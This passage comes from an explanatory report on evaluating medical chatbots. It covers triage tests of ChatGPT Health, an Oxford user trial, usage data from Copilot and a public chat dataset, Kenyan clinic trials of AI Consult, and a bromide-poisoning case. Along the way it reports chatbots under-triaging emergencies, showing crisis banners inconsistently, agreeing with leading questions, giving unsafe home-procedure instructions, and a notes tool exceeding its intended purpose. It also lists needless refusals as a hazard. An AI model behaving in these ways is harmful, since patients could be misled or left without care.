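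Translating the Japanese prompt back into English gave about the same emergency-room rate as the original English, so bad translation does not seem to be the cause. Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language. Adding a sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the rate by up to 76.7 percentage points for prompts in languages other than English. Placing an English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%.

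With 30 answers per language, 30% is nine answers and 6.7% is two. A gap between nine and zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of symptoms. Someone has to decide which advice is right before calling any of these answers a failure.

That decision is not obvious, because health systems differ and the right place to seek care may not be the same in Tokyo as in Texas. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language. Anthropologists consistently preferred answers adapted to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology specialists were divided. But even someone who favours adaptation would probably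 not want a Japanese speaker in Texas to get advice meant for Tokyo. A chatbot could avoid this by asking where the patient is.

Language can also affect accuracy. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models did worse on medical exams in languages other than English. Evidence on dialect is harder to interpret. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested for racial bias by having a model translate prompts into African American Vernacular English, which changed "I have had tremors for a week" to "I been having tremors for a week". As its title indicates, the conclusion about bias can depend on which cue tells the model who the user is. So a hospital that finds no difference when prompts state the patient's race still needs to test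 the model on prompts written the way its patients write.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the most widely reported test of it, published as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

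Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. The researchers varied four factors in each of the 60 versions: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether someone had offered a misleading opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Each factor had two settings, so there were 2⁴ = 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in total. In every prompt, the researchers told the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had decided beforehand which levels were correct, and half of the 60 versions had a single correct answer.

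| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | Too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | Not urgent enough |

In the result that made headlines, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. But those 64 responses came from only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma responses (87.5%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses (15.6%), so a test with a different pair of emergencies could have given almost any total.

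In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), none of the chatbot's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The under-triage rate across all six emergencies is 17.2%, but this is no better as an estimate for real patients, because nobody knows how often each emergency reaches the chatbot. The contrast between the emergencies is more informative. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. In one asthma answer, it identified a warning sign in the blood gases but dismissed it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

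### The effect of context

Misleading opinions had a clear effect only in borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both acceptable. The chatbot's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such an opinion, compared with 8 of 240 without one. Only slightly more than half of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifted recommendations were still medically acceptable, so this effect is much less alarming than the missed asthma attacks.

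Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the test was too small to detect modest differences, so it does not show that the chatbot treats everyone equally. The data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 higher than for white patients.

Laboratory results and vital signs made a much larger difference. Including them reduced the share of overly urgent responses about patients who could safely stay at home from 95.3% to 34.4%. Most people at home have no such results, so a test that includes them will underestimate how often the chatbot sends people to a doctor unnecessarily. Including them did not help in emergencies, where under-triage was 56.2% with them and 46.9% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

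The most troubling result concerned the banner that ChatGPT Health can display with the number of a crisis line. When a 27-year-old patient wrote about thoughts of taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the same message also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, the banner appeared in none. Across seven suicide scenarios with two versions each, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. It appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one.

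### OpenAI's reply and a re-test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading about performance in real situations because health conversations in ChatGPT do not typically unfold that way. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, had given only a limited number of users access, and was still working on safety before a wider release. These are reasonable objections to treating 51.6% as a rate for real use, but they are not evidence that the chatbot does better in conversation, which only a test of such conversations could provide.

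Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested part of the objection. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used five general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote their own 17 scenarios and gave them to the models in two formats. One followed the original test, with a forced choice among four letters and an instruction not to ask questions. The other was an ordinary patient's message with a free-text reply. Accuracy was 63.6% with the forced choice and 70.1% with free text, so even with free text the models gave the wrong level of urgency in about three answers out of ten.

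The difference was much larger in a follow-up test on their asthma case, where they changed only the form of the answer.

| Model | Emergency care advised, forced choice | Emergency care advised, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

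This is strong evidence that a forced choice can make some models look far worse than their free-text advice, but other results in the same paper point the other way. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also took the original study's own messages about asthma and ketoacidosis, in the versions without laboratory results, and removed the format in stages. Six of ten answers advised emergency care with the full original prompt, four of 20 with only the patient's question left, and one of 20 with the message stripped down further. The two graders chose opposite ends of the scale for three other answers, but counting all three as emergency advice raises the last two totals only to five and three out of 20. The numbers are very small, but on the original wording, removing the format mostly made the advice less urgent.

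Another of their checks suggests that the format can't be the whole explanation. They gave GPT-5.2 all 16 variants of the two original cases in the original format, and it advised emergency care every time. On the same 16 asthma prompts, ChatGPT Health, which ran on the smaller GPT-5 mini, had done so only once. Claude Opus 4.6 advised emergency care for 13 of the 16 prompts without a misleading opinion, but for only three of the 16 with one. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Format, wording and model all affected the result, and the effect of each depended on the other two.

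Free-text answers also have to be graded, and here the graders were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both among the models under test. They had to pick out the main recommendation from each answer, and a grader can find a clear recommendation in an answer that would leave a worried patient unsure. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reproduces a ChatGPT reply from May 2026 that contains relevant medical information but mixed signals about what to do now. A forced choice can also mislead, by recording under-triage when the full advice would have been safe.

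On balance, the 51.6% is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, mainly because it rests on two scenarios, but also because the format may have contributed. There is solid evidence that ChatGPT Health missed this particular asthma attack under these conditions. The objection about format applies less to the inconsistent crisis banner, since the banner was not one of the four options. The re-test did not examine the banner. It also used only single messages, so it does not show how any of these systems would do after several rounds of questions.

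### A randomised trial with the public

All the experiments described so far used messages written by researchers, clinicians, Reddit users or other models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in the United Kingdom wrote their own. The trial, led from the University of Oxford, ran from August to October 2024.

Each participant read up to two of ten invented scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about daily life, so participants had to decide what to mention. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced the choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario,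 and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

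The trial needed a control group without a chatbot to show whether the models help or harm people, and not only that people do worse than models. The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in their choice of care, which matters more for safety. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

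With 600 responses per group and about 43% correct, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly 5.6 percentage points, and somewhat larger if responses about the same scenario are alike. A chatbot could therefore have improved or worsened people's choices by a few points without the trial showing a significant difference.

### Where the conversations broke down

The transcripts show how the information was lost between the model and the final answer. The researchers searched each conversation for relevant conditions and compared what they found with the results from the models working alone.

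| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The average drop is about 26 points. One reason is that people left out information. Of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could say. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model.

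The second drop was larger. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answer about half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

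The models also made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, a model recommended part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number, although the participants were in Britain. Two other people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient given the second answer could have died. Experiments on harmful requests found similar sensitivity to wording.

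Even when given the full scenario, the models in the trial chose the wrong course of action in nearly half of cases, and Llama 3 did so in just over half. These results do not fit well with the occasional summary of the trial as good models let down by their users. Naming one relevant condition is also an easy test for a model that can give a long list.

### Whether simulated users predict the result

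Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so testers often have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. They gave a model the patient's details and the two questions, let it consult each of the three chatbots, and ran 300 such conversations.

The simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the human results. Their choices of care also varied much less than those of real participants given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

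More importantly, the simulation did not reliably show which scenarios people would find difficult. For the choice of care, Bean and colleagues fitted a straight line relating simulated patients' scores to real people's scores. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher, real people scored only two to three points higher, depending on the chatbot. For relevant conditions, there was no relationship. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, these slopes are uncertain, but they don't support replacing people with this kind of simulation. Gourabathina and colleagues' conversational results also depended on simulated patients, so it isn't clear how well they apply to real ones.

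Scores on exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did when using the models. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard medical exam benchmark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Answering an exam question doesn't require the model to ask a person for details they have left out.

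Developers may be able to build better simulated patients, for instance by instructing them to forget details, describe symptoms vaguely and misunderstand advice. Developers would first have to check them against real people, as in this trial. Even a simulation that matches people's results with one chatbot might not match them with another that asks more questions.

### Newer models and newer trials

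The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, so its results may not hold for current models, which know more medicine and reason at length before answering. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

Better medical knowledge would help most with the choice of care, where the models on their own were often wrong. It could do little for recognising conditions, because the old models already named a relevant one in 94.9% of cases. To improve there, models would have to ask about missing symptoms and give advice that is hard to misread. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests mostly skip the questioning of the patient, because someone has already turned the patient's experience into a tidy case. It cites a classic study of 80 new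 outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans.

A newer model might well be better at this, and OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT Health to ask follow-up questions. But users still have to answer them and act on the advice, and even the doctors in the experiment by Wu and colleagues often left out the model's good suggestions. The 2024 trial's percentages are therefore out of date, but its finding that people fail to give the model information and pick out what matters in its replies is likely to stay relevant for longer.

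Researchers have also begun to test newer systems with patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) studied a diagnostic chatbot in a primary care clinic. Feasibility studies mainly show whether a system can work in a given setting. The most direct way to test whether today's chatbots help people at home choose the right care would be to repeat the Oxford trial with current models and the same kind of control group.

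### From an experiment to a real service

Experiments with rewritten messages are good at isolating causes. If two prompts differ only in a friend's remark, and repeated answers differ consistently, the remark is the likely reason. But the designers choose how often each variant appears, and that choice affects the overall rate. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases, half of the prompts contained a misleading opinion, and the chatbot's recommendation shifted in 40 of 480 responses, or 8.3%. If only one real message in 20 contained such an opinion, the same figures would give a rate of 3.8%.

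Trials with people include omissions and misunderstandings that researchers would not think to write into a prompt, but they are artificial in other ways. The Oxford participants were healthy volunteers who earned £2.25 for imagining they had symptoms described on the screen. A person with real chest pain may describe it more fully, or may panic and write only a few words. The ten scenarios also counted equally, although some are much rarer than others in real life.

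Therefore, neither design can give the failure rate of a real service. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a similar point about both *Nature Medicine* studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He calls performance in real-world triage the litmus test for these systems and thinks human clinicians currently do better there.

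## What medical use of chatbots looks like in practice

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, or billions a week, are about health care. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health care questions every day. If one answer in 100,000 were dangerous, a billion messages would produce 10,000 dangerous answers. The actual number depends on what people ask, how they ask it and what they do with the answer.

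### What people ask about

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot by purpose. The conversations, from January 2026, came from around the world, and about 45% were in English. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, left out business and educational accounts.

| Purpose of the conversation | Share |
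|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic work | 11.6% |
| Symptoms, test results and health worries | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness, diet and lifestyle | 9.0% |
| Existing conditions, medicines and ongoing care | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1% |
| Insurance and costs | 2.7% |
| Health apps and devices | 0.4% |

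The two categories that cover personal symptoms and conditions make up 18.9% of conversations. The true share of personal questions is probably higher, because the largest topic under general information is how particular treatments, medicines and procedures work, and some of the people asking are presumably taking the medicine themselves.

The failure rate testers calculate depends on where they draw this line. With the unsafe rates assumed earlier (5% for questions that seek advice and 1% for the rest), the Copilot mix gives an overall rate of 1.8% if only the symptom and condition categories count as personal, and 3.4% if general information also counts.

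About one in seven conversations on symptoms or conditions are about someone other than the user, such as a child or an elderly parent. A chatbot that assumes the user is the patient could give an adult's dose for a child. The mix of subjects also varies by device. Symptoms are the second most common subject on phones, while academic work and paperwork are among the most common on desktop computers.

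Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing become more common in the evening and at night. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. Conversations spread evenly around the clock would give about the same share (73%) if clinics close at weekends, since they would then be open for only 45 of the 168 hours in a week. Still, many users get their answer when they can't easily check it with a doctor.

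### How people phrase their questions

Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, filtered two public collections of chatbot conversations, one of them WildChat, down to about 11,000 English conversations in which people wanted health information. The average user message in the resulting dataset, HealthChat-11K, is only 24 tokens long, or perhaps 18 words.

In 55% of the conversations the user sent one message, and in 18% the user sent four or more. A test made of single messages therefore resembles most conversations, but only about a quarter of the roughly 25,000 user messages in the dataset come from one-message conversations.

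People often leave out details that would change the answer. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. The first answer could have been correct for most people but useless to this user. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, such as describing their situation. The exception was mental health, where people frequently began by explaining what was wrong.

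Many users also ask leading questions, which suggest the answer they hope to get. Asking "Will this drug work for my condition?" invites agreement in a way that "What is the best drug for my condition?" doesn't. Leading questions made up about 23% of messages asking about treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them and agreed that 18 (24%) asked about an inappropriate treatment. These figures suggest that about one in 18 messages about treatment is a leading question about an inappropriate one. In one case, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on a child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only a professional should do it, but also gave instructions for doing it.

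The 24% is uncertain because the clinicians often disagreed. One judged 26 of the treatments inappropriate and the other 28, but they agreed on only 18 of these, which gives a kappa of about 0.48. The dataset has other weaknesses. Some of the conversations are years old, and people may hold back when they know their messages will be published. A model did most of the filtering, and in a sample an expert checked, about 15% of the conversations the model had kept did not belong. Paruchuri and colleagues also found it hard to tell patients from students, and some users pretend to be clinicians to get a franker answer.

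### How this compares with medical tests

Published medical tests contain a much narrower mix of questions than chatbots get in practice. Draelos and colleagues tested only questions that seek advice and took about a third of them from children's health. In the Copilot data, infant and child health accounts for 6.8% of conversations about symptoms, although some questions about children will fall under other topics. Medical exam cases state the relevant facts at the start and don't hint at a preferred treatment. Few tests cover insurance or paperwork, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone but could still delay care.

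The Copilot categories do not separate emergencies from other symptoms, so the most important number is missing, which is how often someone describes an emergency such as a heart attack or a severe asthma attack. In the triage test of ChatGPT Health, emergencies made up 13% of the responses with a single correct answer. The share in actual use could easily be ten times smaller, and a failure rate for the whole service would change accordingly.

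### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Conversation records show what people ask, but researchers have to follow patients through real visits to learn whether a system improves care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports a study of this kind at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most primary care in Kenya comes from clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda gave some of its clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes.

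The tool runs each time the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision.

Penda gave a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the AI tool. A visit counted in the AI group if every clinician who saw the patient had access, and in the control group if none did. There were 20,589 visits in the AI group and 18,990 in the control group. The tool ran silently during control visits so the researchers could see what it would have flagged.

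A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians didn't know which group a visit belonged to or what the study was about. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table gives the reductions for the main study period. The error rates are calculated from those reductions and the reported number of visits needed to prevent one error.

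| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 57% | 49% |

All four reductions were statistically significant, but the panel still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. The panel's ratings were also inconsistent, with only fair agreement between two physicians on whether the same visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

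The physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was about 600 characters long, versus 490 in the control group. A fuller note can look like better care even when the patient gets the same treatment. History-taking, which improved the most, is especially susceptible to this problem. Fuller notes are a less convincing explanation for why clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong medicine less often.

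When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% rather than 12.7%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had already shaped the notes in the AI group. A clinician who edits a note until one OpenAI model no longer flags problems may also be raising the rating that another OpenAI model will give it.

### What changed between the versions

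In the first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda's staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from this period and found no harmful output, although one case had too little documentation to judge. By the rule of three, 99 harmless outputs are compatible with up to 3% of all outputs being harmful.

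The second version, introduced in January 2025, ran automatically. In its first month, treatment errors were 4.3% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that advice often came too late because the system was slow. They cut the average wait to under three seconds and stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics don't offer. They also coached clinicians and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and how that compared with their colleagues.

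At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group. GPT-4o was the tool's default model, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the software and people around the model. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

### What happened to the patients

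Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients.

Staff also filed 12 safety reports, two of which concerned deaths. AI Consult had raised red alerts in both cases. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, had a clinician in the control group, who couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, treated early in the study when alerts did not appear reliably on the screen. A test of the model alone would probably have counted both alerts as successes. In three other reports, all from the AI group, the tool missed a problem, which in one case was a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.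 The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

OpenAI funded this study and several of its employees were authors, so a separate trial of almost the same tool is valuable. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which affected 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that patients did better, and it makes a large benefit unlikely. But experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in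 the AI group's notes as better, as they had in the first study.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 1.1% plainly so. These alerts interrupt the clinician and concern serious problems, so a 4.2% rate of bad advice matters. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23.2% of cases, which can protect patients from bad advice but can also keep them from benefiting from good advice.

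Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the tool was safe, but caution in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers did not attribute any of the serious adverse events to the tool, but with 4,693 patients in the AI group, the tool could still cause such events in up to about six in 10,000 patients, by the rule of three.

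### Systems that talk to patients

AI Consult reads notes written by trained clinicians, who then decide whether to follow its advice. A chatbot for patients lacks both protections, because people without clinical training write the messages and decide whether to follow the advice. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has the strongest recent design for testing such a chatbot. The study randomly assigned people to a control arm or to one of two versions of an AI agent that helps patients prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians then rated the conversations without knowing which arm they came from.

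With the agent, 93.7% of sessions received a positive safety rating at every step that applied, compared with 96.4% in the control arm. For clinical appropriateness, the figures were 93.7% with the agent and 91.6% without it. Neither difference was significant. About one session in 16 with the agent was rated below "positive" for safety at some step, although such a rating doesn't mean that anyone was in danger. The analysis covered only conversations with a completed survey and a report from the patient 14 days later, so it would miss patients who gave up in frustration or became too ill to reply.

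*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes the feasibility study mentioned in the previous section. One hundred adult patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston chatted with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. There was no control group. One measure of safety, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, was how often the conversations had to be interrupted. Even with no interruptions, 100 conversations would leave an upper bound of 3% on the interruption rate.

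That bound would apply only to patients like those in the trial. The trial's exclusions included children, pregnancy-related visits, psychiatric concerns and patients whose records don't list English as a primary language, according to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah. These are some of the groups for whom a chatbot's mistakes could matter most. The randomised study that Google Research is planning should at least provide a comparison group.

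### Rare conversations about mental health

Patients with psychiatric concerns use ordinary chatbots, though a clinic study may not include them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
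| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000.

These figures describe what users write, not how well ChatGPT answers. In the formula for R, they estimate p(x), and someone still has to measure r(x) for these conversations. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

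OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. Software that wrongly flagged only one ordinary message in 10,000 could produce the whole 0.01% reported for psychosis or mania. Human judgement is also uncertain, since mental-health clinicians rating whether the chatbot's replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

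### A case of bromide poisoning

Some failures become known only because a patient ends up in hospital. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe one in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he later began to hallucinate. The doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, which is now rare.

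The case shows that this kind of harm can happen and suggests how. A man asks what can replace chloride, and the chatbot names bromide, perhaps because bromide can replace chloride in cleaning products. The chatbot doesn't ask what the substitute is for, the man assumes the answer applies to food, and nobody corrects him for three months. An evaluator can test for this by asking about chemical substitutes without stating a purpose and checking whether the model asks what the substitute is for.

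Even in this case, the evidence for the first step is weak, because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. That makes his account plausible, but it doesn't show what he typed or read.

The case also can't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many people asked ChatGPT the same question and acted on the answer. One poisoning among 100 such people would mean a risk of 1%, while one among a million would mean a risk of one in a million. Other people may also have been poisoned without a doctor making the connection or writing it up. Doctors are more likely to publish an unusual case than a common one, so bad answers that delay treatment for chest infections may do more harm overall and never appear in a journal.

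### Harm after the conversation ends

OpenAI's own record of the bromide conversation, if it still exists, would probably look harmless, because it would contain a question about chloride and an answer that is correct for some purposes, but not the purchase, the three months of use or the hospital stay. Most harm from medical advice happens after the user has closed the chat. Unhappy users also rarely show it in the chat. In HealthChat-11K, only about 2% of conversations contained a negative reaction such as disagreement or distress, and the conversation typically ended soon afterwards.

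A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety. In Penda's follow-up data, 7.9% of patients whom a physician judged to have received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were satisfied when they got the medicine they wanted, whether or not they needed it. A chatbot that agrees with a leading question could please its users in the same way.

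Researchers can contact people afterwards, but those who reply may differ from those who don't. Among the 38.5% of patients who responded to Penda's calls, the AI group did half a percentage point better. If the AI group had done one point worse among those who didn't respond, it would have done about 0.4 points worse overall.

Consent and eligibility rules also limit which patients these studies cover. Korom and colleagues could include only the 78% of eligible visits for which patients had agreed to the use of their data. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival and people who could not be contacted later. These rules are ethically and practically justified, but they tend to exclude the sickest and most isolated patients, so a study's failure rate may be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

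Privacy protection limits what researchers can learn from chatbot conversations. In the Copilot study, software removed identifying details and a model wrote a short English summary of each conversation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues analysed only the summaries. This protects users well and still lets the researchers count topics, but a summary such as "user asks about a headache" doesn't show whether the user mentioned a stiff neck or whether the chatbot asked about one.

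## Designing an evaluation for one medical deployment

Suppose a hospital group wants to put a chatbot on its website and expects 50,000 conversations a month. The group rents a commercial model, writes a system prompt and connects the model to a search of the group's leaflets. Questions the chatbot shouldn't answer go to a telephone line staffed by nurses. Before opening the service, the group needs to know how often the chatbot will give the group's own patients dangerous answers.

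### Intended use and hazards

The hospital begins by writing down what the chatbot does and for whom. The chatbot gives adults information in English about symptoms, medicines and appointments, and tells them how urgently to seek care. It doesn't diagnose, prescribe or change a dose, and it passes questions about children and pregnancy to the nurses. Parents will ask about their children anyway, so the test has to include such questions and check that the chatbot passes them on.

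Stating a language model's intended use in writing doesn't ensure that the model stays within it. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs a programme called AI Airlock, in which developers test how the rules apply to their products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes TORTUS, a tool that drafts notes of medical consultations. The tool went beyond its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and in 20% with them. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the developers ran and analysed these tests themselves, so the exact percentages need independent confirmation. Even so, the hospital should have its graders check whether each reply stays within the intended use.

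The next step is a list of hazards, with the harm each could do.

| Hazard | Worst likely harm | Where the team tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to send an emergency to emergency care | Death | Emergencies |
| Gives dangerous advice about a medicine, or omits a vital warning | Death or serious injury | Medication questions |
| Gives other dangerous advice | Serious injury | Routine questions |
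| Refuses or evades a question it could answer safely | Delay, or the patient guesses | Routine and medication questions |
| Sends someone to hospital needlessly | A wasted journey and a busier emergency department | Routine questions |

Published lists of harms can help evaluators decide what to test. Corbeil and colleagues' five patient-safety policies cover dangerous advice, overconfident diagnosis, unlicensed practice of medicine, misinformation and bias. Bias is easy to overlook, and one of their test questions is whether people with tattoos are less trustworthy when they report pain. But the list has no separate entry for missed emergencies or needless refusals.

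To find hazards that nobody has listed, the hospital can ask its clinicians to spend a few afternoons trying to make the chatbot fail. Corbeil and colleagues cite a larger exercise in which 80 clinicians, trainees and engineers tested older GPT models with 376 cases based on clinical notes.

### Finding realistic inputs

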